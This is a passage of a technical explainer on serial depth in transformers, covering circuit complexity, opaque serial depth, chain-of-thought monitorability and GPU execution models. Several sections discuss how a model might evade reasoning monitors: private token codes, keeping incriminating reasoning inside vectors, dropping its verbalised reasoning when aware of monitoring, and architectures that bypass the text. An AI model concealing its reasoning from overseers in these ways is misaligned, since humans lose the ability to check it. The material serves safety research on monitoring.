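# How much serial depth an AI system has: theoretical models of computation compared with real hardware and language models

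## What serial depth is and why it is measured in AI systems

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Work is the total number of operations. Extra processors can reduce the time a given amount of work takes, but they can't shorten the longest chain, because each step in it has to wait for the previous result. Computer scientists have long studied work and serial depth separately. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken up serial depth because it affects how much a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, can work out before it has to output any text.

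A person adding eight numbers with a pocket calculator keeps a running total and makes seven additions. Each addition after the first needs the previous result, so the serial depth is seven. Four people could instead add the numbers in four pairs at the same time. Two of them would then add the four results in two pairs, and one would add the last two. This still takes seven additions, but the serial depth is only three. For n numbers, both methods take n − 1 additions, but adding in pairs reduces the depth to log₂ n, rounded up. For a million numbers, that depth is only 20.

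The tree works because addition is associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently doesn't change the sum. Multiplication and taking a maximum can be done in a tree for the same reason, and neural networks consist largely of such reductions, operations that combine many numbers into one. Other computations don't seem to allow this. As far as anyone knows, applying a cryptographic scrambling function a thousand times, each time to the previous output, takes a thousand rounds in order.

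### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all of today's leading LLMs are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers, usually a few dozen, updates these vectors in sequence. Within each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last layer's vector for the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and starts the next forward pass.

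Serial depth depends on the direction in which information flows through the model. Attention at layer 10 combines vectors that came out of layer 9, so information moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, never down. Suppose a 40-layer model computes an intermediate result in layer 30. Layers 31 to 40 can build on it, for the same token and for later ones, but layer 5 cannot use it directly for any token, because all of its input comes from layer 4. The result can reach the lower layers only by affecting the token the model outputs, which enters layer 1 on the next pass.

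If a 40-layer model doesn't feed its generated tokens back in as input, its longest chain of sequential steps is 40 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. If it does, generating a thousand tokens allows up to 40,000 layers in sequence. But each token passes on little information compared with the model's internal state. Google's small model Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits, while the vector inside the model has 1,152 numbers. The web page *opaque serial depth* reports that Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, described transformers on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "wide but shallow", meaning that each forward pass does a lot of computation in parallel but few steps in sequence.

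Some experimental designs add a second route from late computation back to early computation. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a model that repeats its layers several times per token and overwrites the stored results of an early repetition with those of a late one. The early repetitions for the next token can then start from late results, so the chain of serial steps can grow with every token without passing through the text. What follows applies to the ordinary transformer.

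### The argument that long reasoning must show up in the text

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to be black boxes that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where people could observe only their behaviour. Today's reasoning models instead write a chain of thought (CoT), a text of intermediate reasoning that the model reads back before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers must do this on hard tasks, which require working memory to keep intermediate results and build on them. Any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought, because there is no other route from late layers back to early ones. A model that completes such a task has therefore put part of its reasoning into text. Because the model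 learned from human writing, it tends to use words much as people do, so a monitor can by default understand the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument leaves much open. A model could use the tokens in a private code. The property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so the text could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the vectors. It is also unknown whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between a model that needs to think out loud and one that merely tends to. A model that writes out its reasoning from habit may stop, for instance if it becomes aware of being monitored. Serial depth bears only on whether the model needs to think out loud. The argument that it does covers "sufficiently difficult" tasks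 but gives no figure for how difficult they must be. Finding that figure requires knowing how much serial computation fits between one token and the next.

This became a public dispute in September 2026. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that OpenAI built part of its model GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*). Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

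Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes the remark. The remark doesn't specify a unit of depth, and if two models' layers differ in construction, the ratio between their depths can change depending on whether someone counts layers or the arithmetic inside them.

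### Why a count of layers is not a definition

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) reject the obvious approach of counting layers because nobody has settled what a layer is. Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors (rescale them to a standard size), and this step could count as a separate layer or as part of a neighbouring one. It is also unclear whether an attention layer should count for more than a linear map, which only multiplies a vector by a table of fixed weights.

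Their rules for individual operations let us calculate these depths. Suppose that vectors have 4,096 entries and that one step can combine at most two numbers. A linear map computes all its products in one step, then sums 4,096 of them for each output entry in a tree of 12 levels, giving a depth of 13. A normalisation squares every entry, sums the squares in a tree of the same size, divides by the number of entries, adds a small constant, takes an inverse square root and multiplies twice. The six steps besides the sum bring its depth to 18. People counting layers might well include the linear map but usually leave out the normalisation, even though it is deeper.

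Attention is much deeper than a linear map. With 1,024 tokens of text and comparisons over 128 numbers, a plain version takes 57 steps: 13 to prepare the vectors, 8 to compare two tokens, 12 to turn the 1,024 scores into proportions, 11 to form the weighted sum and 13 for a final linear map. Unlike the depth of a linear map, this total rises with the length of the text.

Layer counts can also understate serial depth when a model runs the same layers more than once. In an example from Sheffield and colleagues, replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice halves the number of layers listed in the file but leaves the chain of steps about the same length. Layer counts are still a rough guide among similar models. Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of layers and the depth of the underlying arithmetic across open-weight models, with some recent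 designs as exceptions.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take their definition of serial depth from complexity theory, the mathematical study of the resources needed to solve problems. A circuit represents a computation as a network of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. In their circuits, each gate applies either an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or maximum, to two numbers, or a function made up of smooth pieces to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output.

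Circuits of different depths can compute the same function, as the two ways to add eight numbers showed. The depth of a neural network is therefore defined as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function as the network, provided that the number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input would count as a fairly shallow circuit for any function. The definition doesn't depend on how programmers divide up the code, so there is no need to decide what counts as a layer.

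Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by treating the generation of a whole answer as one large circuit, with a copy of the model for each generated token and wires from each token to the later copies. An analyst then marks the points in the circuit that people can interpret, always including the overall input and output. The computation between a marked point and the marked points that feed it is a function that nobody can interpret, and it has its own depth. The opaque serial depth is the greatest of these depths.

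For an ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought, every token is a marked point, so the longest unreadable stretch is the single forward pass that produces the last token, when the text is longest. Another thousand tokens of reasoning lengthen the whole computation but leave its opaque depth almost unchanged. If the tokens in the chain of thought are no longer marked points, consecutive passes form one unreadable stretch, and a thousand of them have about a thousand times the opaque depth of one.

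The measured depth therefore depends heavily on who decides which points to mark as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) computed an upper limit on serial depth for a Google model that refines many tokens together over repeated steps. The limit was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if what passes between the steps is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content of a marked point, or asking whether training shaped that content to resemble human writing. Both approaches leave room for judgment. Sheffield and colleagues try to reduce it with a variant called NLS depth, which counts tokens as readable only if their meanings come from pre-training on human-understandable material. Such tokens still count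 if later training has made the text hard to follow.

### Gates, layers and tokens

In practice, people count serial steps in gates, layers or tokens. Only the gate has an exact definition, and it allows comparisons between architectures that have no layers in common. But a single gate step does not correspond closely to a meaningful intermediate result. For example, 12 of the 13 steps in the linear map above add up one long list of products.

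Layers are closer than gates to how engineers build models and to what researchers can observe, since researchers can record the vectors after each layer and see what has changed. But one layer can have several times as many gates in sequence as another. Each token corresponds to an entire forward pass, which is dozens of layers and thousands of gates deep in current models. Tokens are the natural unit for the chain of thought, where anyone can count them, but counting them doesn't reveal what happens inside a pass.

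### What an architecture permits and what a model uses

Finding the shallowest circuit for a given neural network is probably intractable. But the program that runs the model already describes one circuit, and the depth of that circuit is an upper limit on the minimum depth. This limit can be higher than necessary. For example, a program might compute the sum of six products plus a constant in five steps: one for the multiplications, three to add the products in pairs, and one to add the constant. Including the constant in the pairwise addition as a seventh term saves a step, because seven terms can still be added in three steps.

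A depth bound is an upper limit on a model's serial depth that follows from its architecture alone. Developers can compute it before training the model, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published software that does so within seconds. Having the bound this early is much of its appeal as a safety measure, because a company could consider it when deciding what to build, whereas tests of how well people can monitor a model can only be run once the model exists.

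Effective serial depth is the number of dependent steps that a trained model actually uses on a task, which may be far below the bound. Every token passes through all the layers, even when the first few would have been enough, and training may spread across 60 layers work that 20 could do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that deeper models tend to perform better, with diminishing returns, and examines whether the added layers do anything new.

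If a task needs more serial steps than the upper bound on a model's serial depth allows, no amount of training will get the model to do it within one forward pass. However, a bound of several thousand gates is not evidence that the model can carry out several thousand steps of reasoning without writing them out. Using the bound to rule out a task also requires knowing how many serial steps the task needs, and for most tasks of interest complexity theorists have only unproven conjectures about that number.

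A count can be correct for an idealised machine and still may not show what a real model can do. The idealised machine has a processor for every gate and, by definition, the best possible circuit. Real models run on chips with far fewer processors, and training finds their circuits by trial and adjustment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that practice is often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum. Sheffield and colleagues call their measure an imperfect proxy, to be used alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model and what the model can do without a chain of thought.

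## What complexity theory proves about models of fixed depth

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. They choose what a single gate may do, then ask how deep the circuits must become as the input gets longer. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each length n. They let the number of gates grow no faster than a polynomial in n. A family has constant depth if a single limit on depth holds for all its circuits.

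Four complexity classes matter most for transformers. The definitions here follow *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Class | What one gate may do | Depth allowed | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND or OR of any number of bits, NOT of one bit | constant | checking whether any bit is 1 |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | constant | adding n whole numbers |
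| NC1 | AND or OR of two bits, NOT of one bit | proportional to log n | composing n permutations of five objects |
| P | as in NC1 | any depth that a polynomial number of gates permits | working out the output of a given circuit |

A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0 by showing that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even that it is smaller than P, although most theorists believe both.

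### One transformer, two depths

A threshold gate can count how many of its n input bits are 1 and compare the total with a threshold k in one step, and a fixed number of layers of such gates can add n whole numbers. Gates with two inputs need a tree of log₂ n levels for the same sum. Attention adds up contributions from every token in the text, so the depth of a transformer depends on which gates the theorist allows.

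Measured in threshold gates, a transformer with a fixed number of layers has constant depth. Measured in the two-input operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, its depth is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. The O means that the depth is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. The log D comes from sums over the entries of a vector, and the log T from attention's sums over tokens. The plain attention layer in the previous section took 57 steps for 1,024 tokens, including two sums over tokens that were each ten levels deep. For about a million tokens, each sum has 20 levels and the layer takes 77 steps. "Constant depth" and the formula with logarithms are both correct, because they measure depth in different operations.

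### How precision changes the answer

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can reproduce a transformer's forward pass, so everything a transformer can do in one pass is in TC0. The proof assumes that each number in the model has O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the text but not to pack a long text into one vector. Earlier work had allowed infinitely precise numbers and concluded that transformers could carry out any computation. With limited precision, a forward pass is a fixed number of additions, multiplications and divisions in sequence, some of them over many numbers at once, and threshold circuits can do each of these in constant depth.

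The theorem is proved without any conjecture, but most conclusions about what transformers cannot do depend on one. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations, for example, if TC0 is smaller than P. They need an assumption even to show that transformers cannot solve satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which most theorists expect to take exponential time. They also propose a parallelism tradeoff, in which any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this idea speculative and add that the limits might help models learn by narrowing the range of functions to search.

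The precision of real models doesn't grow with the length of the text. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 256 and 258, so a program that adds ones in this format never gets past 256, because 257 rounds down to 256. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2, a Meta model that uses BF16 and reads up to 4,096 tokens, therefore cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. Rounding also breaks associativity, which trees depend on. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

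Li and colleagues found that a modelled transformer that rounds to a fixed number of bits after every operation can solve only problems in AC0 in a single pass. On long enough inputs, such a model cannot even compute parity. For a number of bits that grows with log n, they proved the TC0 limit again, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Their paper left open whether the limit also holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

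*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) uses a different rounding assumption, in which the model keeps a more precise running total while computing a sum and rounds only the result. Under this assumption, a model built only from attention layers still needs intermediate text to compute parity, and the length of that text must grow as a power of the input length. Steifer also showed that a hybrid model with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can both compute parity and look up one bit of the input without intermediate text. The recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and updates a memory of fixed size. Qwen3-Next, an open model with 48 layers, mixes the two kinds of layer in a similar way.

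Steifer's limit on attention does not depend on any unproven conjecture, because it relies on Håstad's theorem about parity, the problem of telling whether n bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Håstad showed that to compute parity, AC0 circuits of depth d need a number of gates that grows roughly like 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)). Other circuits can compute it with little depth. A tree of two-input gates takes a number of steps proportional to log n, and threshold gates need only constant depth. Whether a fixed-depth transformer can compute parity can therefore depend on how it rounds.

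### What a chain of thought adds

Li and colleagues also proved that for any circuit with T gates, some transformer of constant depth can simulate the circuit in T steps of chain of thought. Each token the model writes is the value of one gate. The vector that marks a token's position also records what type of gate comes next and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the small network inside the layer combines them. The new value then enters the next forward pass at layer 1.

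With a polynomial number of tokens, a model of this kind can solve every problem in P. The construction stores the circuit in the position vectors, so each input length gets its own program. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to obtain them.

A very short chain of thought adds nothing to what the model can do in principle. If each token is 0 or 1 and the model writes ten of them, only 1,024 texts are possible. A circuit can check all of them at once, find the one the model would have written, and return its answer. If the number of tokens grows only as log n, the number of possible texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays within the permitted size and its depth remains constant. The chain of thought must therefore grow faster than log n to take the model beyond its complexity class.

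### Composing 1,024 permutations

There are 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Suppose the input lists n of these permutations and the task is to find the single permutation that results from applying them all in order. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so anyone with constant-depth threshold circuits for it could build such circuits for every other problem in the class. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for every n in one pass, at least with the fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision that Li and colleagues assume. A transformer of fixed depth can solve it by generating a chain of thought of about n tokens.

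When n = 1,024, composing the permutations one after another takes 1,023 steps. The order of the permutations matters, but composition is associative, so a tree like the one for adding numbers also works here and needs only ten rounds. Each composition is a lookup in a table of 14,400 entries, one for every ordered pair of permutations.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language with such a tree, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once. Composing permutations fits this description because the machine only has to track which of the 120 rearrangements it has reached. Each round takes several layers, partly because the model has to compute which positions take part in it.

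For 1,024 permutations the formula gives 45 layers, and for about a million it gives 85. Many models have dozens of layers, so the theorem that no fixed depth is enough for every length doesn't rule out composing 1,024 permutations in one pass. The formula describes only one construction, and a shallower one may exist, so it doesn't show that a model with 32 layers would fail. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on a restricted set of 60 permutations, the required depth rose by 4.8 layers for each doubling of the length. If their fitted line continues beyond the depths they tested, 1,024 permutations would need about 32 layers.

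The formula also implies that the construction can handle at most 64 permutations with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. The paper reports 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding up. The proof uses an idealised form of attention that takes input only from the highest-scoring tokens, so the exact numbers may not apply to ordinary attention.

### Other problems that logarithmic depth can solve

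Many other problems have similar shortcuts. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) finds them using massively parallel computation, a theoretical model in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. The paper shows that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any computation that takes R rounds, provided that each machine's memory is small enough. Conversely, the machines can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Each machine may do any amount of computation on the data it holds between exchanges, and the paper's transformers may likewise do any amount of computation on each token's vector within a layer. Depth here counts only how often information has to move between tokens, so it is a coarser measure than depth in gates.

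Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer can find which points in a graph (a network of points and links) are connected. The number of layers it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the largest distance between any two connected points, counted in links along the shortest route. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for a related problem, deciding whether a route exists between two given points, shows how this can work. The model first marks every pair of points joined by a direct link. It then marks pairs that share a neighbour, which covers routes of up to two links. Each repetition doubles the length covered, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 links.

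This construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, or 32 layers for 128 points. It also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or more than two million for 128 points, so the layer count alone greatly understates the computation required.

Sanford and colleagues also showed that logarithmic depth is close to the best possible for connectivity in transformers of moderate width, if the unproven one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell whether n points form one large ring or two rings of half the size.

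### Problems with no known shortcut

For other problems in P, theorists know of no tree or doubling trick. One example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a circuit given its description and starting bits. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, because each may depend on those before it. The problem is P-complete, which means a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows with log n cannot solve such problems at every input length unless every problem in P can be solved efficiently in parallel.

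Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that problems like this are common in practice. They call a problem inherently serial if no family of threshold circuits with polynomially many gates can solve it in depth that grows only as a power of log n. Their hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial steps and not just more parallel computation. Under this definition, composing permutations is a parallel problem, even though it probably defeats any transformer of fixed depth. A claim that transformers "cannot solve serial problems" can therefore refer to all problems that defeat fixed-depth transformers, or only to the harder ones that are inherently serial in this sense.

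Their clearest example is a row of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under one set of eight rules, known as Rule 110, such a row can imitate any computer. As far as theorists know, there is no general way to predict the row many updates ahead without working through the updates in between. Idealised billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so predicting many colliding bodies is just as hard in the worst case.

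Liu and colleagues extend the argument to mathematical questions. Solving a grade-school word problem means working through a graph of quantities in which each depends on earlier ones, much as in the circuit value problem. This part of the argument is weaker because the theory concerns graphs that grow without limit, while a school problem has only a few steps, which may fit within a model's layers.

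Planning bears most directly on monitoring. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states. In each state it chooses an action, the action and chance together determine the next state, and each move brings a reward. Planning means finding the actions with the highest expected total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, citing a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, write that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem if widely believed conjectures hold. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

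Liu and colleagues constructed decision processes in which choosing even approximately optimal actions is inherently serial. They also explain why it is hard to estimate in parallel how well a plan will turn out. The reward at step 500, for example, depends on the state at that step, which depends on everything that came before. A parallel machine could guess whole sequences of states and check all their steps at once, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the plan. These results concern decision processes in general and don't establish how many layers a model needs to plan ten moves. Many practical planning problems also have structure that allows shortcuts.

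As practical evidence, Liu and colleagues cite a simulated walking task in which a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096. They also cite mathematics benchmarks on which one long chain of reasoning outperformed a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. These findings fit the hypothesis but don't prove that the tasks are inherently serial, since deeper networks and longer reasoning could help for other reasons.

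### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

Some theorists have proved limits without assuming anything about the circuit classes. They study function composition, which amounts to following a chain of look-ups. If one table lists each person's manager and another lists each person's landlord, finding the landlord of Ada's manager requires composing two functions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably once the tables have more entries than the layer has parameters.

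Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the result to several layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They showed that a model with L layers cannot follow a particular chain of L look-ups if H × d × p is at most n^(1/16^L). Here H is the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each attend to the text separately), d is the length of their vectors, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the input. The proof uses the fact that in most language models a token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens, which limits how much information can pass from one part of the text to another.

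With realistic sizes of 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the product in the formula is 65,536. The theorem then applies to a one-layer model only if the input is longer than 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷, and to a two-layer model only if it is longer than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem settles a theoretical question that earlier work had left to conjecture, but it doesn't rule out any task that a real model might face.

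A bound for state-space models, a different architecture, comes closer to practical sizes. These models read text in order and carry forward a state of fixed size instead of looking back over all the tokens. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with L layers can follow L + 3 look-ups in tables of N entries only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where d is now the size of the state. A model with four more layers can do the same with a single number as its state in each layer, stored in about log N bits.

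Suppose such a model has 48 layers and a state of 128 numbers of 16 bits each. If the unknown constant in the bound is about 1, the bound rules nothing out until the tables have about 29 billion entries. Zubić and colleagues also found that a chain of thought written after the whole input doesn't remove the limit, because by then the model has discarded parts of the tables. The bound therefore reflects limited memory as well as limited depth. Zubić and colleagues warn that the bound applies to another task only if someone can translate function composition into that task without enlarging the input too much or changing its order.

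### How far the theorems reach

Every real model has a maximum input length, and up to that length a vast lookup table of constant depth can solve any problem. A theorem about inputs of unlimited length therefore rules out a particular task for a real model only once someone has worked out the constants. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own result doesn't prevent transformers from solving hard problems when the input is short.

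Complexity classes also describe how hard it is to solve a problem exactly on every input, including the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues compare easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many squares independently, with hard ones, in which each square depends on others. A method that must always succeed has to solve the hard puzzles, but a model that mostly meets easy ones could do well without that ability. An approximate answer may also be enough in practice, and may take far fewer steps. These exceptions matter to someone who wants assurance that a model cannot plan something harmful without writing it down, because the harmful plan might be an easy case.

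Like a depth bound, a proof that suitable weights exist is no evidence that training will find them, so the 45-layer construction for permutations doesn't show that a large language model with 45 layers can compose 1,024 of them. Li et al. and Sanford et al. also trained small transformers on such tasks, and their results broadly matched their theorems.

Theorists reply that developers can use growth rates even when the constants are uncertain. In Merrill and Sabharwal's permutation experiments, about five extra layers doubled the number of permutations a model could handle. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations, and at a width of 1,024 the model managed about 30. If that trend continued, reaching 1,024 permutations by width alone would take vectors with about 2¹⁴⁸ entries. Developers can therefore tell that adding layers works better than adding width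 for this task without knowing the exact constants. The same reasoning led Merrill and Sabharwal to suggest that a model could repeat some of its layers more often as its input gets longer.

Merrill and Sabharwal present their formulas as guidance for choosing a model's depth, and a developer can use them that way for regular languages and graph connectivity. For P-complete problems, the theory implies only that logarithmic depth will probably fail on long enough inputs. It doesn't give the input length at which a model with 80 layers would have to start writing out its steps.

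## How a GPU carries out the steps that theory counts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify using circuit depth to measure serial computation by noting that a machine with one processor for every gate can run a circuit of depth d in time proportional to d. Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many thousands of operations at once, but far fewer than a model needs for each token. This section uses the example of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 11,662 gates.

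### What the idealised machine leaves out

When Gemma 3 27B generates a token, it multiplies each of its 27 billion weights by a number and adds each product to a sum. That takes roughly 54 billion operations, not counting attention's comparisons with earlier tokens. The idealised machine would need a separate arithmetic unit for each operation, with every weight already stored beside its unit. Each unit would work for one step per token and be idle during the others.

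The idealised machine also moves results between gates instantly, although even light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Each gate takes one step, whether it adds two numbers or computes an exponential. On a GPU, the time an operation takes depends heavily on where its numbers are stored. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a read from the GPU's main memory takes roughly twenty times as long as a read from the small fast memory inside the processor.

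If there are fewer processors than gates, some gates have to wait their turn. Richard Brent showed in 1974 how much time this can add. If a circuit has W gates and depth D, then p processors can finish it in a number of steps T, where

T ≤ W/p + D.

Brent's bound follows from running the circuit one level at a time. On p processors, a level with w gates takes w/p steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step. Over all D levels, rounding adds fewer than D steps to the W/p steps that the circuit's W gates require. No schedule can finish in fewer than W/p steps or fewer than D steps, so Brent's bound is at most twice the shortest possible time.

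Adding 1,152 numbers, for example, takes 1,151 additions and has a depth of 11 when done in a tree. With 32 processors, Brent's bound is about 47 steps, but 40 are enough. Each processor adds up 36 numbers in 35 steps, and a tree combines the 32 results in 5 more.

For a large language model on a real chip, W/p is by far the larger term. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (Chowdhury, Silvestri and Vella, 2019) describes NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017 with 640 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. Each tensor core can do 64 multiplications per clock tick and add the products to running totals, so the whole chip can do 40,960. Even with every tensor core always busy, 27 billion multiplications would take about 659,000 ticks. If each gate took one tick, the depth of 11,662 would add less than 2% to that. The depth would become the larger term only if a chip did more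 than fifty times as much per tick.

### Models that include the cost of communication

Brent's bound limits the number of processors but ignores the time they take to exchange results. The parallel random-access machine (PRAM), which theorists have used since the 1970s, does the same. Its processors work in lockstep and share one memory, and any processor can read or write any cell in one step. Unlike a circuit, a PRAM has a program that can choose memory addresses as it runs, and rules for what happens when two processors write to the same cell.

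Leslie Valiant's bulk-synchronous parallel model (BSP), from 1990, includes the time that communication takes. It divides a program into supersteps. In each one, the processors compute on data they already hold, exchange messages, and then wait at a barrier until all of them have finished. A superstep takes time w + g × h + l, where w is the longest computation time on any processor, h is the largest number of messages that any processor sends or receives, g is the time per message, and l is the time for the barrier.

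Because messages and barriers take time, a deeper computation can be faster than a shallower one. Suppose that an addition and a message each take one unit of time and a barrier takes 100. If each level of the tree for 1,152 numbers needs a message, a barrier and an addition, the 11 levels take 1,122 units. Instead, 32 processors could each add up 36 numbers, and 31 of them could send their totals to the last one, which adds them to its own total one after another. This takes 35 + 31 + 100 + 31 = 197 units, less than a fifth of the time, even though the longest chain of additions grows from 11 to 66.

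LogP, which David Culler and colleagues published in 1993, describes individual messages and does not require barriers. It has four parameters: the latency L of the network, the overhead o that a processor spends on sending or receiving a message, the minimum gap g between consecutive messages, and the number of processors P. A short message takes L + 2o. The processors are busy only during the overhead, so they can do other work while the message travels. GPU programmers rely heavily on this overlap.

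None of these models describes hardware that multiplies whole matrices, so Chowdhury and colleagues add a tensor unit to an ordinary sequential computer. The unit multiplies a matrix with n rows and √m columns by one with √m rows and √m columns in time proportional to n√m + ℓ, where ℓ is the time needed to start the unit. In an early Google chip, √m is 256, and the unit is a grid of 256 × 256 small multipliers. These hold the weights while rows of input move across the grid and partial sums move down it. Because the weights stay in place, a long stream of rows needs only one start-up. The model requires n to be at least √m, so in the model, a unit of this size takes as long to process one token as 256 tokens.

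Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their model's single tensor unit is a major weakness, since real boards have hundreds. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025) adds that one cannot analyse work and depth separately in a model with a single unit. It instead assumes many matrix units and counts each of their operations as one step. Depth measured this way is again in different units from depth in two-input gates.

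### One matrix multiplication on a GPU

Suppose a model reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens and represents each token as a vector of 1,152 numbers, the size used in Gemma 3 1B. A linear map that turns these vectors into new vectors of the same size produces a table with 1,024 rows and 1,152 columns. Each entry is a dot product, the sum of 1,152 products.

The computer starts the multiplication by launching a kernel, a program that thousands of threads on the GPU run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that the kernel divides the output table into tiles and assigns each tile to a block of threads. Each block runs on one of the GPU's multiprocessors. With tiles of 256 × 128 entries, this example has 36 tiles, so two thirds of the 108 multiprocessors on NVIDIA's A100 would be idle. Smaller tiles would use more of the multiprocessors, but the blocks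 would read the same inputs more often.

The number of tiles can affect running time more than the amount of arithmetic does. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a multiplication has exactly 108 tiles and fills the A100 once. A slightly larger one has 117 tiles, and the nine left over need a second round that takes nearly as long as the first, so the total time roughly doubles even though the dot products are the same length.

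NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA*, a guide to general matrix multiplication (GEMM), describes how a block moves along the summed dimension in slices. If a slice covers 64 of the 1,152 products, the block goes through its loop 18 times. Each time, it copies the next pieces of both matrices from main memory into the multiprocessor's fast memory, and tensor-core instructions multiply them and add the products to running totals. The program loads the next slice while computing the current one. This hides much of the delay from main memory, but every addition to a total still needs the previous value of that total.

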